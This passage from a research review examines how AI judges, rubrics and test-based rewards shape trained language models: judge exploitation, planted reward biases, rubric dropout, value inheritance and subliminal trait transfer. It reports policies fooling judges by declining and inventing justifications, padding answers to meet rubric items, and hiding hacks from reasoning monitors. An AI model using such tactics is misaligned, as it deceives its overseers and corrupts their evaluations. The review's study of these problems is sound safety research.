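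- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, accepting a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

None of these errors requires an elaborate trick. A policy can trigger all of them by mentioning many relevant things briefly.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A better judge reduced exploitation in these runs, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that exploitation will disappear as judges improve. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges scored responses immediately, while others learned from the gold judge's reasoning and reasoned at length before scoring. The researchers then trained policies against the small judges and used the gold judge to grade the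 results.

Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge almost equally well on a fixed set of responses. But when policies trained against judges without reasoning, their scores from those judges rose while their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't solve the problem. Policies that trained against reasoning judges scored very well with both those judges and the gold judge.

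But when the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that the policies had learned to fool the gold judge as well. Their routine was to decline the request and then invent a justification for declining. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. In a creative writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above several much stronger models.

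A stronger judge is an imperfect check on exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues could detect exploitation because the panel rejected what the training judge accepted. If a policy finds a weakness that every judge shares, all their scores rise and the exploitation rate stays low. Using judges from three different companies makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Liu and colleagues discovered the routine only by reading what the policies wrote.

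### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

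On a seven-point scale, the panel without rubrics rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (by 1.10) and conciseness (by 2.91). AI judges often favor long answers, so a bias toward length can't explain why these judges preferred the shorter ones.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or confirm that something undesirable is absent. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

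Under such a rubric, each extra claim is another chance to meet a criterion, and a false claim usually doesn't lower the score. Responses became longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers showed that these changes occurred together but did not change the weights to test whether the rubric caused them. If it did, an AI judge with a checklist can make a model indifferent to qualities the checklist omits, an effect people usually expect from programmatic checks.

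This also makes the HealthBench result look less reassuring. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving on that benchmark, but HealthBench uses rubrics too, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something. Judges without rubrics preferred the starting model's answers over the trained policy's on the HealthBench questions too.

### Planting a bias in the judge

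In ordinary training, nobody knows a judge's biases in advance, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by planting known biases. They trained Qwen3-4B with the reward

reward = clean score + 0.5 · b,

where the clean score comes from a judge applying the rubric, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a particular feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, a tone of kind wishes, praise for the response itself, and a fixed structure. The researchers tested each feature on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering the medical questions in HealthBench.

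They counted exploitation as starting once the reward had clearly separated from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses. This happened in six of the eight runs. The table also gives an odds ratio for the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. This is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds for an unsuccessful one. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful responses.

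| Task | Planted bias | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Kind tone | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Medical questions | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Medical questions | Fixed structure | – | Never |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 0.86 | Step 301 |
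| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Kind tone | – | Never |

Within each task, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature had a higher odds ratio. Six runs are few, but the pattern also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. It fits the earlier mathematics of how a trait grows. Under weak optimization pressure, a feature's growth is roughly proportional to

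p(1 − p) · (0.5 + clean score with the feature − clean score without it),

where p is the share of responses that have the feature and the two clean scores are averages. If self-praising responses have a clean score 0.2 lower than the others, the bonus of 0.5 gives them a net advantage of only 0.3. The factor p(1 − p) also suggests why the policy never exploited two of the biases. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were so rare on those tasks that finding them would have taken much longer training.

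Once exploitation began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed structure, which Qwen3-4B had difficulty producing. Even when the researchers asked for that structure directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus didn't make the structure spread faster.

Self-praise took the longest to appear but hurt performance the most. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. The other two biases that the policy exploited on that task left it slightly above its starting score. Real biases are probably harder to exploit than these, because a planted bias adds the same bonus every time, while the effect of a real one varies with the rest of the response.

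### Changing the criteria during training

A shortcut becomes entrenched partly because the same criteria reward it at every step. Shan and Shao compare exploiting a rubric to overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of one data set so closely that it does worse on others. A standard remedy for overfitting is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the rest can't rely on them. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to criteria in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, they remove a random fraction f of a prompt's criteria and compute the reward from the rest. They score all responses to the prompt in that step on the same criteria, so the scores remain comparable.

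Dropout doesn't change which responses the reward favors on average. Let c_k be the amount that criterion k contributes to a response's advantage over the other responses to the same prompt, before any rescaling. If each criterion survives with probability 1 − f, then

average advantage = (1 − f) · Σ c_k

variance of the advantage = f(1 − f) · Σ c_k².

Suppose one response gets an advantage of 4 from a single criterion, and another gets an advantage of 1 from each of four criteria. At f = 50%, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The training signal is therefore noisier for a trick that satisfies one criterion than for an answer that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for their results.

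In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the largest model on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score Claude gave fell about 22 points from its peak.

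Removing half of the criteria at each step raised the largest model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores changed little. The later decline slowed, but the science score still fell by 16.4 points. The gains varied among the smaller models, and the smallest one gained nothing in medicine when half of the criteria were removed. For the largest model on medical questions, removing 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what makes an answer good.

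Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it further improved the results for every model size in both subjects. A different method, which gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most, did worse than ordinary training.

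These comparisons come from one run per condition, and Claude graded the answers with rubrics too. They therefore show that dropout makes a judge's errors harder to exploit, but not that it helps with faults no criterion mentions. If no criterion penalizes false claims, removing criteria at random can't add that penalty.

### Learned habits or a model of the judge

A policy can exploit a judge in two ways. Training may have reinforced phrases and layouts that happened to score well, or the policy may have an internal model of a judge and use it to predict what the judge will accept.

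The mix of errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found seems to suggest that the policies learned habits rather than ways to exploit a particular judge. The weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three kinds of error were nearly identical for both judges and barely changed during training. A policy that was learning to exploit its judge would presumably shift toward that judge's weakest points as it found them.

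But the mix may reflect the judges more than the policy. If language models tend to make these errors in the same proportions whatever they grade, the exploited errors will have those proportions regardless of the policy's motive. The categories are also broad enough that a policy could replace a crude trick with a better one without changing the mix. Comparing the mix with the judges' errors on the starting model's responses would help distinguish these possibilities.

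The timing of discovery in the planted-bias experiment is better evidence that models learn habits rather than plot against the judge. Self-praise is an obvious tactic, and Qwen3-4B could produce it on request 95% of the time, yet it did not begin exploiting the bias for more than 450 steps. Discovery also depended on whether the favored feature happened to accompany good answers, as plain reinforcement would predict. An AI monitor that read samples of the policy's reasoning and answers one step at a time flagged nothing suspicious in three of the six runs where exploitation occurred, and open plotting would probably have been easier to detect. However, a larger model might have guessed the bias much sooner.

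The routine that Liu and colleagues found looks more like deliberate deception, because it includes an argument for its own acceptance. But those policies answered without any written reasoning, and trial and error could have assembled it piece by piece. Its success with GPT-4.1 could come from either a habit that happens to work on many judges or a general understanding of what AI judges accept, so it doesn't show whether the policies were deliberately deceptive.

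Another measure from Mahmoud and colleagues bears on a more innocent motive, that of simply trying to meet the criteria. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated

gap = average of [log p(response | question) − log p(response | question and rubric)],

with each log-probability averaged over the response's tokens. A gap near zero means that the policy answers as if it had read the rubric even when it hasn't. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking throughout training. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking or began to grow midway, while the judge's scores continued to rise. Late in training, then, the policy was apparently learning something other than how to follow the rubric as it would read it. That something could still be either a set of habits or a picture of the judge.

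A more direct test would change the policy's information about the judge, as the invented documents did for the late o3 checkpoints. Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers, and its prompt now describes a new judge that penalizes padding. A policy that models its judge should stop padding at once, and might also exploit weaknesses mentioned in the description before earning any reward from the new judge. To check that the policy isn't just following a stated preference, another version could say that the user dislikes padding but the judge rewards it.

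A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence, and OpenAI has published examples in which models speculate about hidden tests. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model began to mention hacking less, and the share of its hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

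## AI judges: do models take on the judge's values or its written principles?

An AI judge can shape a model's values without making any mistakes. Suppose a judge has to pick the wiser of two answers about leaving a safe job. One answer stresses independence and the other stresses family, and neither is wrong. If the judge consistently picks the same kind of answer, training will favor that kind. *Value inheritance* is the hypothesis that a model will absorb such preferences from its judge, along with the principles in the judge's prompt.

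### How a list of principles becomes a reward

In the original version of constitutional feedback, Bai and colleagues started with an assistant trained on human ratings only to be helpful. They gave it requests designed to draw out harmful replies, then had it criticize and rewrite each reply four times, using one of 16 principles drawn at random each time. When a user wanted to get into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the assistant first recommended an app, but in its revised reply it called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then trained a pretrained network to imitate the revised replies.

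In a second stage, the newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful request. The researchers gave these to a language model acting as judge, as options (A) and (B), along with one randomly chosen principle. They used the probability the judge assigned to each letter as the label for that pair. They then mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and trained the policy against that reward model.

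During reinforcement learning, the principles affected the policy only through scores from a network trained on a judge's choices. Bai and colleagues write that this stage distills "LM interpretations of a set of principles". Some of the principles are very open to interpretation, such as one under which the judge picks the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

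The judge's confidence also affects the trained policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% for one reply implies a reward gap of log(0.99 / 0.01), or about 4.6, while a label of 60% implies a gap of only 0.4. Judges that reasoned before choosing were nearly always certain, and policies trained on their labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these labels to between 40% and 60%, which made the implied gaps roughly ten times smaller without changing the principles.

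The exact wording of the principles may have mattered less than a general idea of harmlessness. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Using more principles didn't noticeably improve the revisions' harmlessness scores.

### The text, the reading and the leanings nobody wrote down

A policy could inherit three different things from this process:

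- *The principles as written*, such as a rule against flattering users.
- *The judge's reading of the principles*, including what it counts as flattery and how much weight it gives the rule.
- *Unwritten leanings*, such as a taste for independence over family, which affect the judge's choices where the principles are silent.

Developers' written principles have become much more detailed since 2022. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers helpfulness, harm, honesty, human oversight and how Claude should balance its instructions. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, and tests its models for compliance with it.

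Anthropic and OpenAI also use written principles outside the judge's prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, describes two examples. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), researchers trained models on documents that explain the reasons for good behavior. This improved behavior on new tests more than demonstrations alone did, and some of the benefit survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, from 2024, trains models to reason through a written safety specification before they answer. These methods expose models to the principles directly, so the models might follow them even if the judge's scores had little effect.

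The judge's reading can also contradict the text. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 behaviors that a judge can score separately. They kept 89 that were relevant to their prompts. Three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, then ranked sets of responses under the guidance of the constitution and scored each response for the 89 behaviors. For each model, the researchers fitted a reward of the form

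r(x, y) = Σ w_k s_k(x, y),

where s_k is the response's score for behavior k, and the weights w_k are the ones that best reproduce the model's rankings. A positive weight means that the model tended to favor the behavior.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, so sycophancy's weight should be negative. All three models ranked responses with the same constitution as guidance, but the weight was negative for GPT-OSS, close to zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma. These weights are estimates, and some of the 89 behaviors overlap. If Gemma's sycophantic responses were also warmer in a way that no other item captured, part of the positive weight might reflect a preference for warmth.

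Gaebler and colleagues then changed selected weights by hand. For each prompt, they picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. After training with a larger penalty for sycophancy, the models' ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the models also became less sycophantic when rating arguments. In a separate test, changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean, even on topics left out of training.

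So the weights implied by a judge's reading can affect behavior well beyond the graded examples. But this experiment trained models to imitate selected responses, which optimizes the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning does. Each model was also its own judge, so it is hard to separate what the model inherited from what it already had.

### Leanings that reward models bring from pretraining

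Constitutional feedback involves a second network, the reward model, which might have leanings of its own. Developers usually build it by training an existing language model to predict preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the original model's leanings survive this training.

The researchers studied ten leading open reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" There were 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing. The researchers compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals (such as "success"), and *communion*, the forming and keeping of relationships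 (such as "friends").

As answers for "the greatest thing", Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for "the worst thing". The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Both families still scored communion words highly. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 and 2.33.

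The underlying language models differed in the same way, both before and after instruction tuning. To show how prominent the difference is, Christian and colleagues ran the formula for the ideal trained policy backwards. If training had turned model π₁ into model π₂, the reward responsible would be

r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, this is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever use, so the researchers weighted the log ratio by the token's average probability:

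score = ½(π₁ + π₂) · log(π₂ / π₁).

A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores about 0.48. A word that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a larger log ratio but scores only about 0.000003. When the researchers compared two small models this way on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

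Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preference comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then held steady from about a third of the way through. In runs with different amounts of data, closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even that many did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two. A pair of reward models from other developers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

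Christian and colleagues expect policies to reflect the words that reward models score highest, but they tested only the reward models and did not train any policies to check. The same limit applies to *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which found that reward models represent the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. One-word answers are also unusual, and in a full response, differences in accuracy or clarity could easily outweigh a mild preference for freedom over love.

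If the leaning reaches the policy, it could be hard to recognize. Suppose a Llama policy starts with log-odds of 1 in favor of "freedom" over "love", and a Llama-based reward model scores "freedom" 0.2 higher. Under the formula for the ideal policy, training at β = 5 adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the log-odds, so the odds go from about 2.7 to 7.4. The final preference comes partly from the policy's own pretraining and partly from the reward model's, and both favor "freedom". Training a Gemma policy against the Llama-based reward model would help separate the two sources, because their leanings would conflict.

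### From the grader to the policy

Gaebler and colleagues traced a bias from preference labels into trained policies. The task was to recommend one of two occupations to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. Only the person's name and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers started with labels that preferred non-stereotyped recommendations and reversed a share of them, from none to many. They fitted reward models to these labels, used the reward models to select responses, and trained policies to imitate the selected responses.

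With ordinary neural reward models, more biased labels led to policies that made more stereotyped recommendations. This was true even for movies, although the biased training concerned only jobs. Bias in the grader's data can therefore spread to a related subject.

The policies trained with the rubric-based reward changed little, however biased the labels were. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the reward could not directly encode the stereotype. The missing criterion kept a bias out, unlike in the medical rubrics discussed earlier, where missing criteria let false claims go unpunished. This protection would weaken if scores on another item happened to correlate with the stereotyped answers.

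The researchers planted this bias in the labels, perhaps at strengths that no real judge would show. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a more natural case, in which researchers changed the judge during reinforcement learning but kept the same prompts, rubrics and starting policy. A judge from Anthropic's Sonnet series rewarded longer responses, and more of the resulting policy's outputs hit the length limit. A preference for length is hardly a moral value, and part of it may be the common error of giving credit for padding. But since every judge used the same rubrics, the difference came from how this judge applied them.

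### Traits that travel through scores alone

A judge's trait could also reach a policy through scores for text unrelated to the trait. Researchers call this kind of transfer *subliminal learning*. In the original experiments, a teacher model with a favorite animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student that imitated them came to prefer the same animal. A judge's scores carry far less information than a teacher's text.

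In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote the number sequences itself. The judge was a second copy of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, given a prompt about loving a particular animal. In each set of five sequences, the researchers labelled as preferred the one whose probability rose most when they added the animal prompt, and as rejected the one whose probability rose least. After training on these pairs, the student gave "lion" a higher probability than a control model did on 96% of question variants. Training with the labels swapped reduced this to 4%. The corresponding figures were 80% and 2% for "cat", but only 44% and 28% for "panda".

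*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether this also happens when the student generates new text throughout training and receives only scores. Two small student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's starting model, either prompted or further trained to have a favorite animal. Each list's reward was the log-probability the judge gave it.

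Each run had a twin that started from the same weights but had a judge with a different favorite. For elephants and tigers, the researchers measured the preference B = log p(elephant) − log p(tiger) on questions about animals. The transfer was half the difference between the two runs' changes in B:

S = ½ [(change in B with the elephant judge) − (change in B with the tiger judge)].

Comparing twins matters because training on these lists also shifted B for reasons unrelated to the judge's favorite animal, and those shifts were often much larger than the transfer itself.

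After 80 training steps, 18 of the 46 valid combinations of student, judge, type of list and animal pair showed statistically significant transfer, all toward the judge's favorite. The effects were small. A transfer of 0.035 means that the ratio of the two animals' probabilities is about 1.07 (e^0.07) times as high in one run as in its twin. Across the 18 combinations, this ratio differed between twin runs by about 2% to 18%. The animals that students named changed in only two of the twelve combinations where the researchers checked, and neither change was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

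Kim and Choi tested what causes the transfer by splitting each reward into the average of the two judges' scores and the part on which the judges differed. In the two combinations they tried, training on the average alone removed the transfer, even though the policy changed just as much overall.

A simple approximation explains how a score for nonsense words could affect a preference about animals. For one training step,

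change in B ≈ learning rate × Σ A(c) · k(c),

where A(c) is list c's advantage and k(c) measures how far reinforcing that list pushes B toward elephants. The judge's trait therefore moves the student only if the lists it makes the judge favor also tend to have a positive k. Judges scored invented words higher if they shared letters with the name of their favorite animal. Mentioning an animal in the prompt also changed which sizes of number the judge favored.

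These connections depend heavily on the particular network. When the judge came from the other model family, its scores still reflected its favorite animal in nearly every combination, but the experiments didn't establish that this preference transferred to the student. They also didn't establish transfer from larger, 8-billion-parameter judges, even those from the student's own family. Those judges' preferences showed up on different lists, which didn't push the student in the same direction.

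Kim and Choi also repeated the experiment with judges whose prompts expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive. At the final step, four of the twelve combinations showed transfer toward the judge's trait and two showed transfer away from it. In one of those two, a Qwen student trained on scores from a judge that favored rudeness described itself as more polite than its twin did. The strongest effect came from a judge that favored harshness, whose student described itself as harsher. Even so, the choices implied by the students' answers shifted by no more than about one percentage point.

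Much of the signal seems to come from having the animal's name in the judge's prompt, regardless of the attitude toward it, so not all of this should be called inheritance of values. Changing the prompt from loving an animal to hating it left most of the judge's preferences about number size unchanged, and transfer toward the named animal still appeared in three of six combinations. A prompt that just mentioned the animal produced transfer in two.

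The judge in these experiments also differs from one that reads a response and gives a verdict. When Magistrali and colleagues asked a judge with only an animal prompt to choose between two sequences, the expected effect disappeared or reversed for all three animals. When the judge had been trained to love the animal, the effect returned for lions and pandas, but not for cats. Subliminal transfer from judge to policy is therefore real, but weak and unpredictable. The risk is probably greatest when developers use a copy of the policy as the judge.

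The effect does show that a policy can pick up something from its judge without trying to please it. Nothing in the students' lists or scores mentioned animals, so a student had little chance of working out what its judge liked.

### Training on written traits

The strongest evidence that models can take on intended principles comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI. They wrote descriptions of 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and *corrigibility* (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model used these descriptions to generate realistic conversations in 12 areas, such as health, law and engineering. For example, the assistant might be tempted to overstate a medical claim or have to plan a risky software update. Each conversation had its own criteria for what a good response should do and avoid.

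The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with a baseline that received the same amount of training on the ordinary mixture. The new model's average score on unseen conversations about the trained traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations of deception, reward hacking, safety and health, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

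A model trained only on the health conversations improved on 17 of 19 evaluations. On coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.136 to 0.400. This spread from health to other areas initially surprised Jagadeesh and colleagues. They interpret it in terms of personas, as the reverse of the broad misbehavior that training on a narrow fault can cause.

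The improvement depended on the criteria. With the original criteria, the model improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead, it did not improve significantly on any of the ten.

Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the grader that applied the criteria. It was probably an AI judge, since the conversations were synthetic and the criteria resemble rubrics. If so, the experiment shows that written principles can have broad effects when a judge applies them, but it does not test whether the model also picked up the judge's own leanings. Testing that would require a second judge applying the same criteria.

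Harmful prompts also affected the trained model less. Telling the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on health and mental health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the trained model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. Telling them to act as a careful medical adviser helped both about equally, so the trained model hadn't simply stopped responding to instructions.

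The researchers then trained models to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far their scores fell.

| Evaluation | Model before reinforcement learning | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

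Both models got worse at medicine, but the damage spread much less in the model trained on beneficial traits. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

### Could a reward-seeking model do as well?

A model that had learned only what graders like could also improve on most of these evaluations, because the evaluations mostly reward honesty, caution and fairness, as the training criteria did. From the health conversations alone, a model could learn that graders now check for these qualities, then display them in coding tasks too. The experiment with different criteria doesn't rule this out, because a reward-seeking model would also respond to the change in reward.

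Jagadeesh and colleagues address part of this objection with evaluations based on real users' conversations, which should look less like tests. The new model did better on 14 of these 16 evaluations, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 11.5 points on the other 37 (calculated from the overall average). Some of the improvement may therefore depend on the model recognizing a test, although the two groups of evaluations also differ in subject and difficulty. A model that always acts as if it might be graded would also improve on the evaluations based on real conversations.

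Refusals account for some of the gains as well. The new model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%. Refusing is also a safe choice for a model that suspects it is being tested. When the researchers counted only cases where both models answered, the new model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11. But seven of the 20 test the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. The two models scored almost the same on the evaluations of scheming and of deception in written reasoning, which matter most for judging motives.

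The coding results are better evidence against a simple kind of reward-seeking, in which a model learns only to pass the visible tests. Such a model would have kept cheating on impossible tasks, but the model trained on health conversations cheated less. It may still have done so because it predicted that a grader would look for cheating. The results were less clear for the model trained on all 12 areas. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks, it misbehaved about as often as the baseline (47.3% compared with 49.7%).

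The resistance to harmful training is also ambiguous. A model with good values might keep them outside medicine, but a reward-seeking model might also behave well there if it concluded that only medical graders had changed their preferences. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as in the experiment on the late o3 checkpoint, could help distinguish these two explanations, but Jagadeesh and colleagues did not try it.

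## Programmatic checks: what happens to behavior that nothing checks?

A test suite has no leanings for a model to absorb, so the worry about programmatic checks is that the model stops caring about whatever they leave out, but "stops caring" is vague. In the worked example, honest fixes and special-cased code both passed the tests. Training did not change the 4-to-1 ratio of honest fixes to special-cased code, so the model was as inclined as before to choose an honest fix.

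When nothing checks a trait, one of three things can happen to it:

- The trait *persists* at roughly its starting level, because responses with and without it earn the same reward.
- The trait *drifts*, becoming more or less common by accident or because training reinforces whatever is already common.
- Training *trades the trait away*, because responses without it earn more.

The right remedy depends on which of these is happening. A developer can limit drift by holding the model closer to its starting point. If dishonest code passes more often than honest code, holding the model closer will only slow the loss, and the developer needs to change the tests.

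There is some evidence that unchecked behavior persists. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 gave in to users about as often after training on verifiable rewards as before. This result covers only one trait in one model, but we would expect it if answer checkers neither reward nor punish giving in.

The best example of drift is one of the small mathematics models that Zhao and colleagues trained with an answer checker. It settled on a solution format that was less accurate than the alternative, so higher reward can't explain the result. Training with random rewards would be an even cleaner test of drift, because they can't favor any trait on average.

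### Mixed-language reasoning

DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A later reward for using one language slightly reduced performance, which might suggest that the original training had traded readability for accuracy.

But a small gain in accuracy doesn't explain much by itself. With a pass-or-fail reward and strong optimization pressure, the ideal policy drops the failing responses and keeps the passing ones in their starting proportions. Suppose reasoning in one language gets the right answer 79% of the time and mixed reasoning gets it 80% of the time. The odds of mixing then rise by a factor of 80/79, or about 1.3%, which is too small a change to notice.

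Real training takes many small steps, and each step also changes how the model reasons about other problems. A slight advantage for mixing languages could therefore build up over thousands of updates, but so could an accident, such as an early batch in which many of the correct answers happened to mix languages. Training several copies from the same starting point would help distinguish these causes, since a real advantage should push most of the copies toward mixing. Mixed-language reasoning is good evidence that unchecked traits change, but without such a comparison it is weak evidence about why they change.

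### Guessing when the model doesn't know

Saying "I don't know" has a clearer price. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing pays however small p is. If a wrong answer instead costs c, a guess is worth p − c(1 − p), so it pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With c = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with c = 3, only if it is more than 75% sure.

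Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that scoring without such a penalty encourages models, and the labs training them, to attempt every question. The firm makes an exception for work such as coding new features, where an attempt that might fail is still useful.

The effect on the model is less direct than this arithmetic suggests. Suppose the base policy answers a training question correctly 10% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and admits ignorance 30%. At β = 5, the ideal trained policy answers correctly about 94% of the time, answers wrongly 4% and admits ignorance 2%. Wrong answers and admissions both get a reward of 0, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. If the model never answers a question correctly, every response gets a reward of 0 and the update is zero.

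The reward never favors a wrong answer over an admission of ignorance on the same question. If training makes a model bluff more, the increase must come from generalization. Across many questions, attempts sometimes earn reward and admissions never do, so the model develops a habit of attempting answers that carries over to questions where it knows nothing.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures almost exactly this. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In the invented example, the rate is 67% both before and after training.

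When the firm introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one to a difficult question. In late 2026, the lowest rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, was next at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or somewhat over half of those it didn't get right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59% in the firm's November results.

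Knowing more evidently doesn't stop a model from guessing, and even a small model can avoid it. All of these developers probably train heavily on checkable answers, so the spread from 4% to 59% shows that such training doesn't always lead to guessing. It's unclear from the figures whether Google's models guess less because of a penalty for wrong answers, a different mix of training or something else.

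### Code that passes the tests without doing the task

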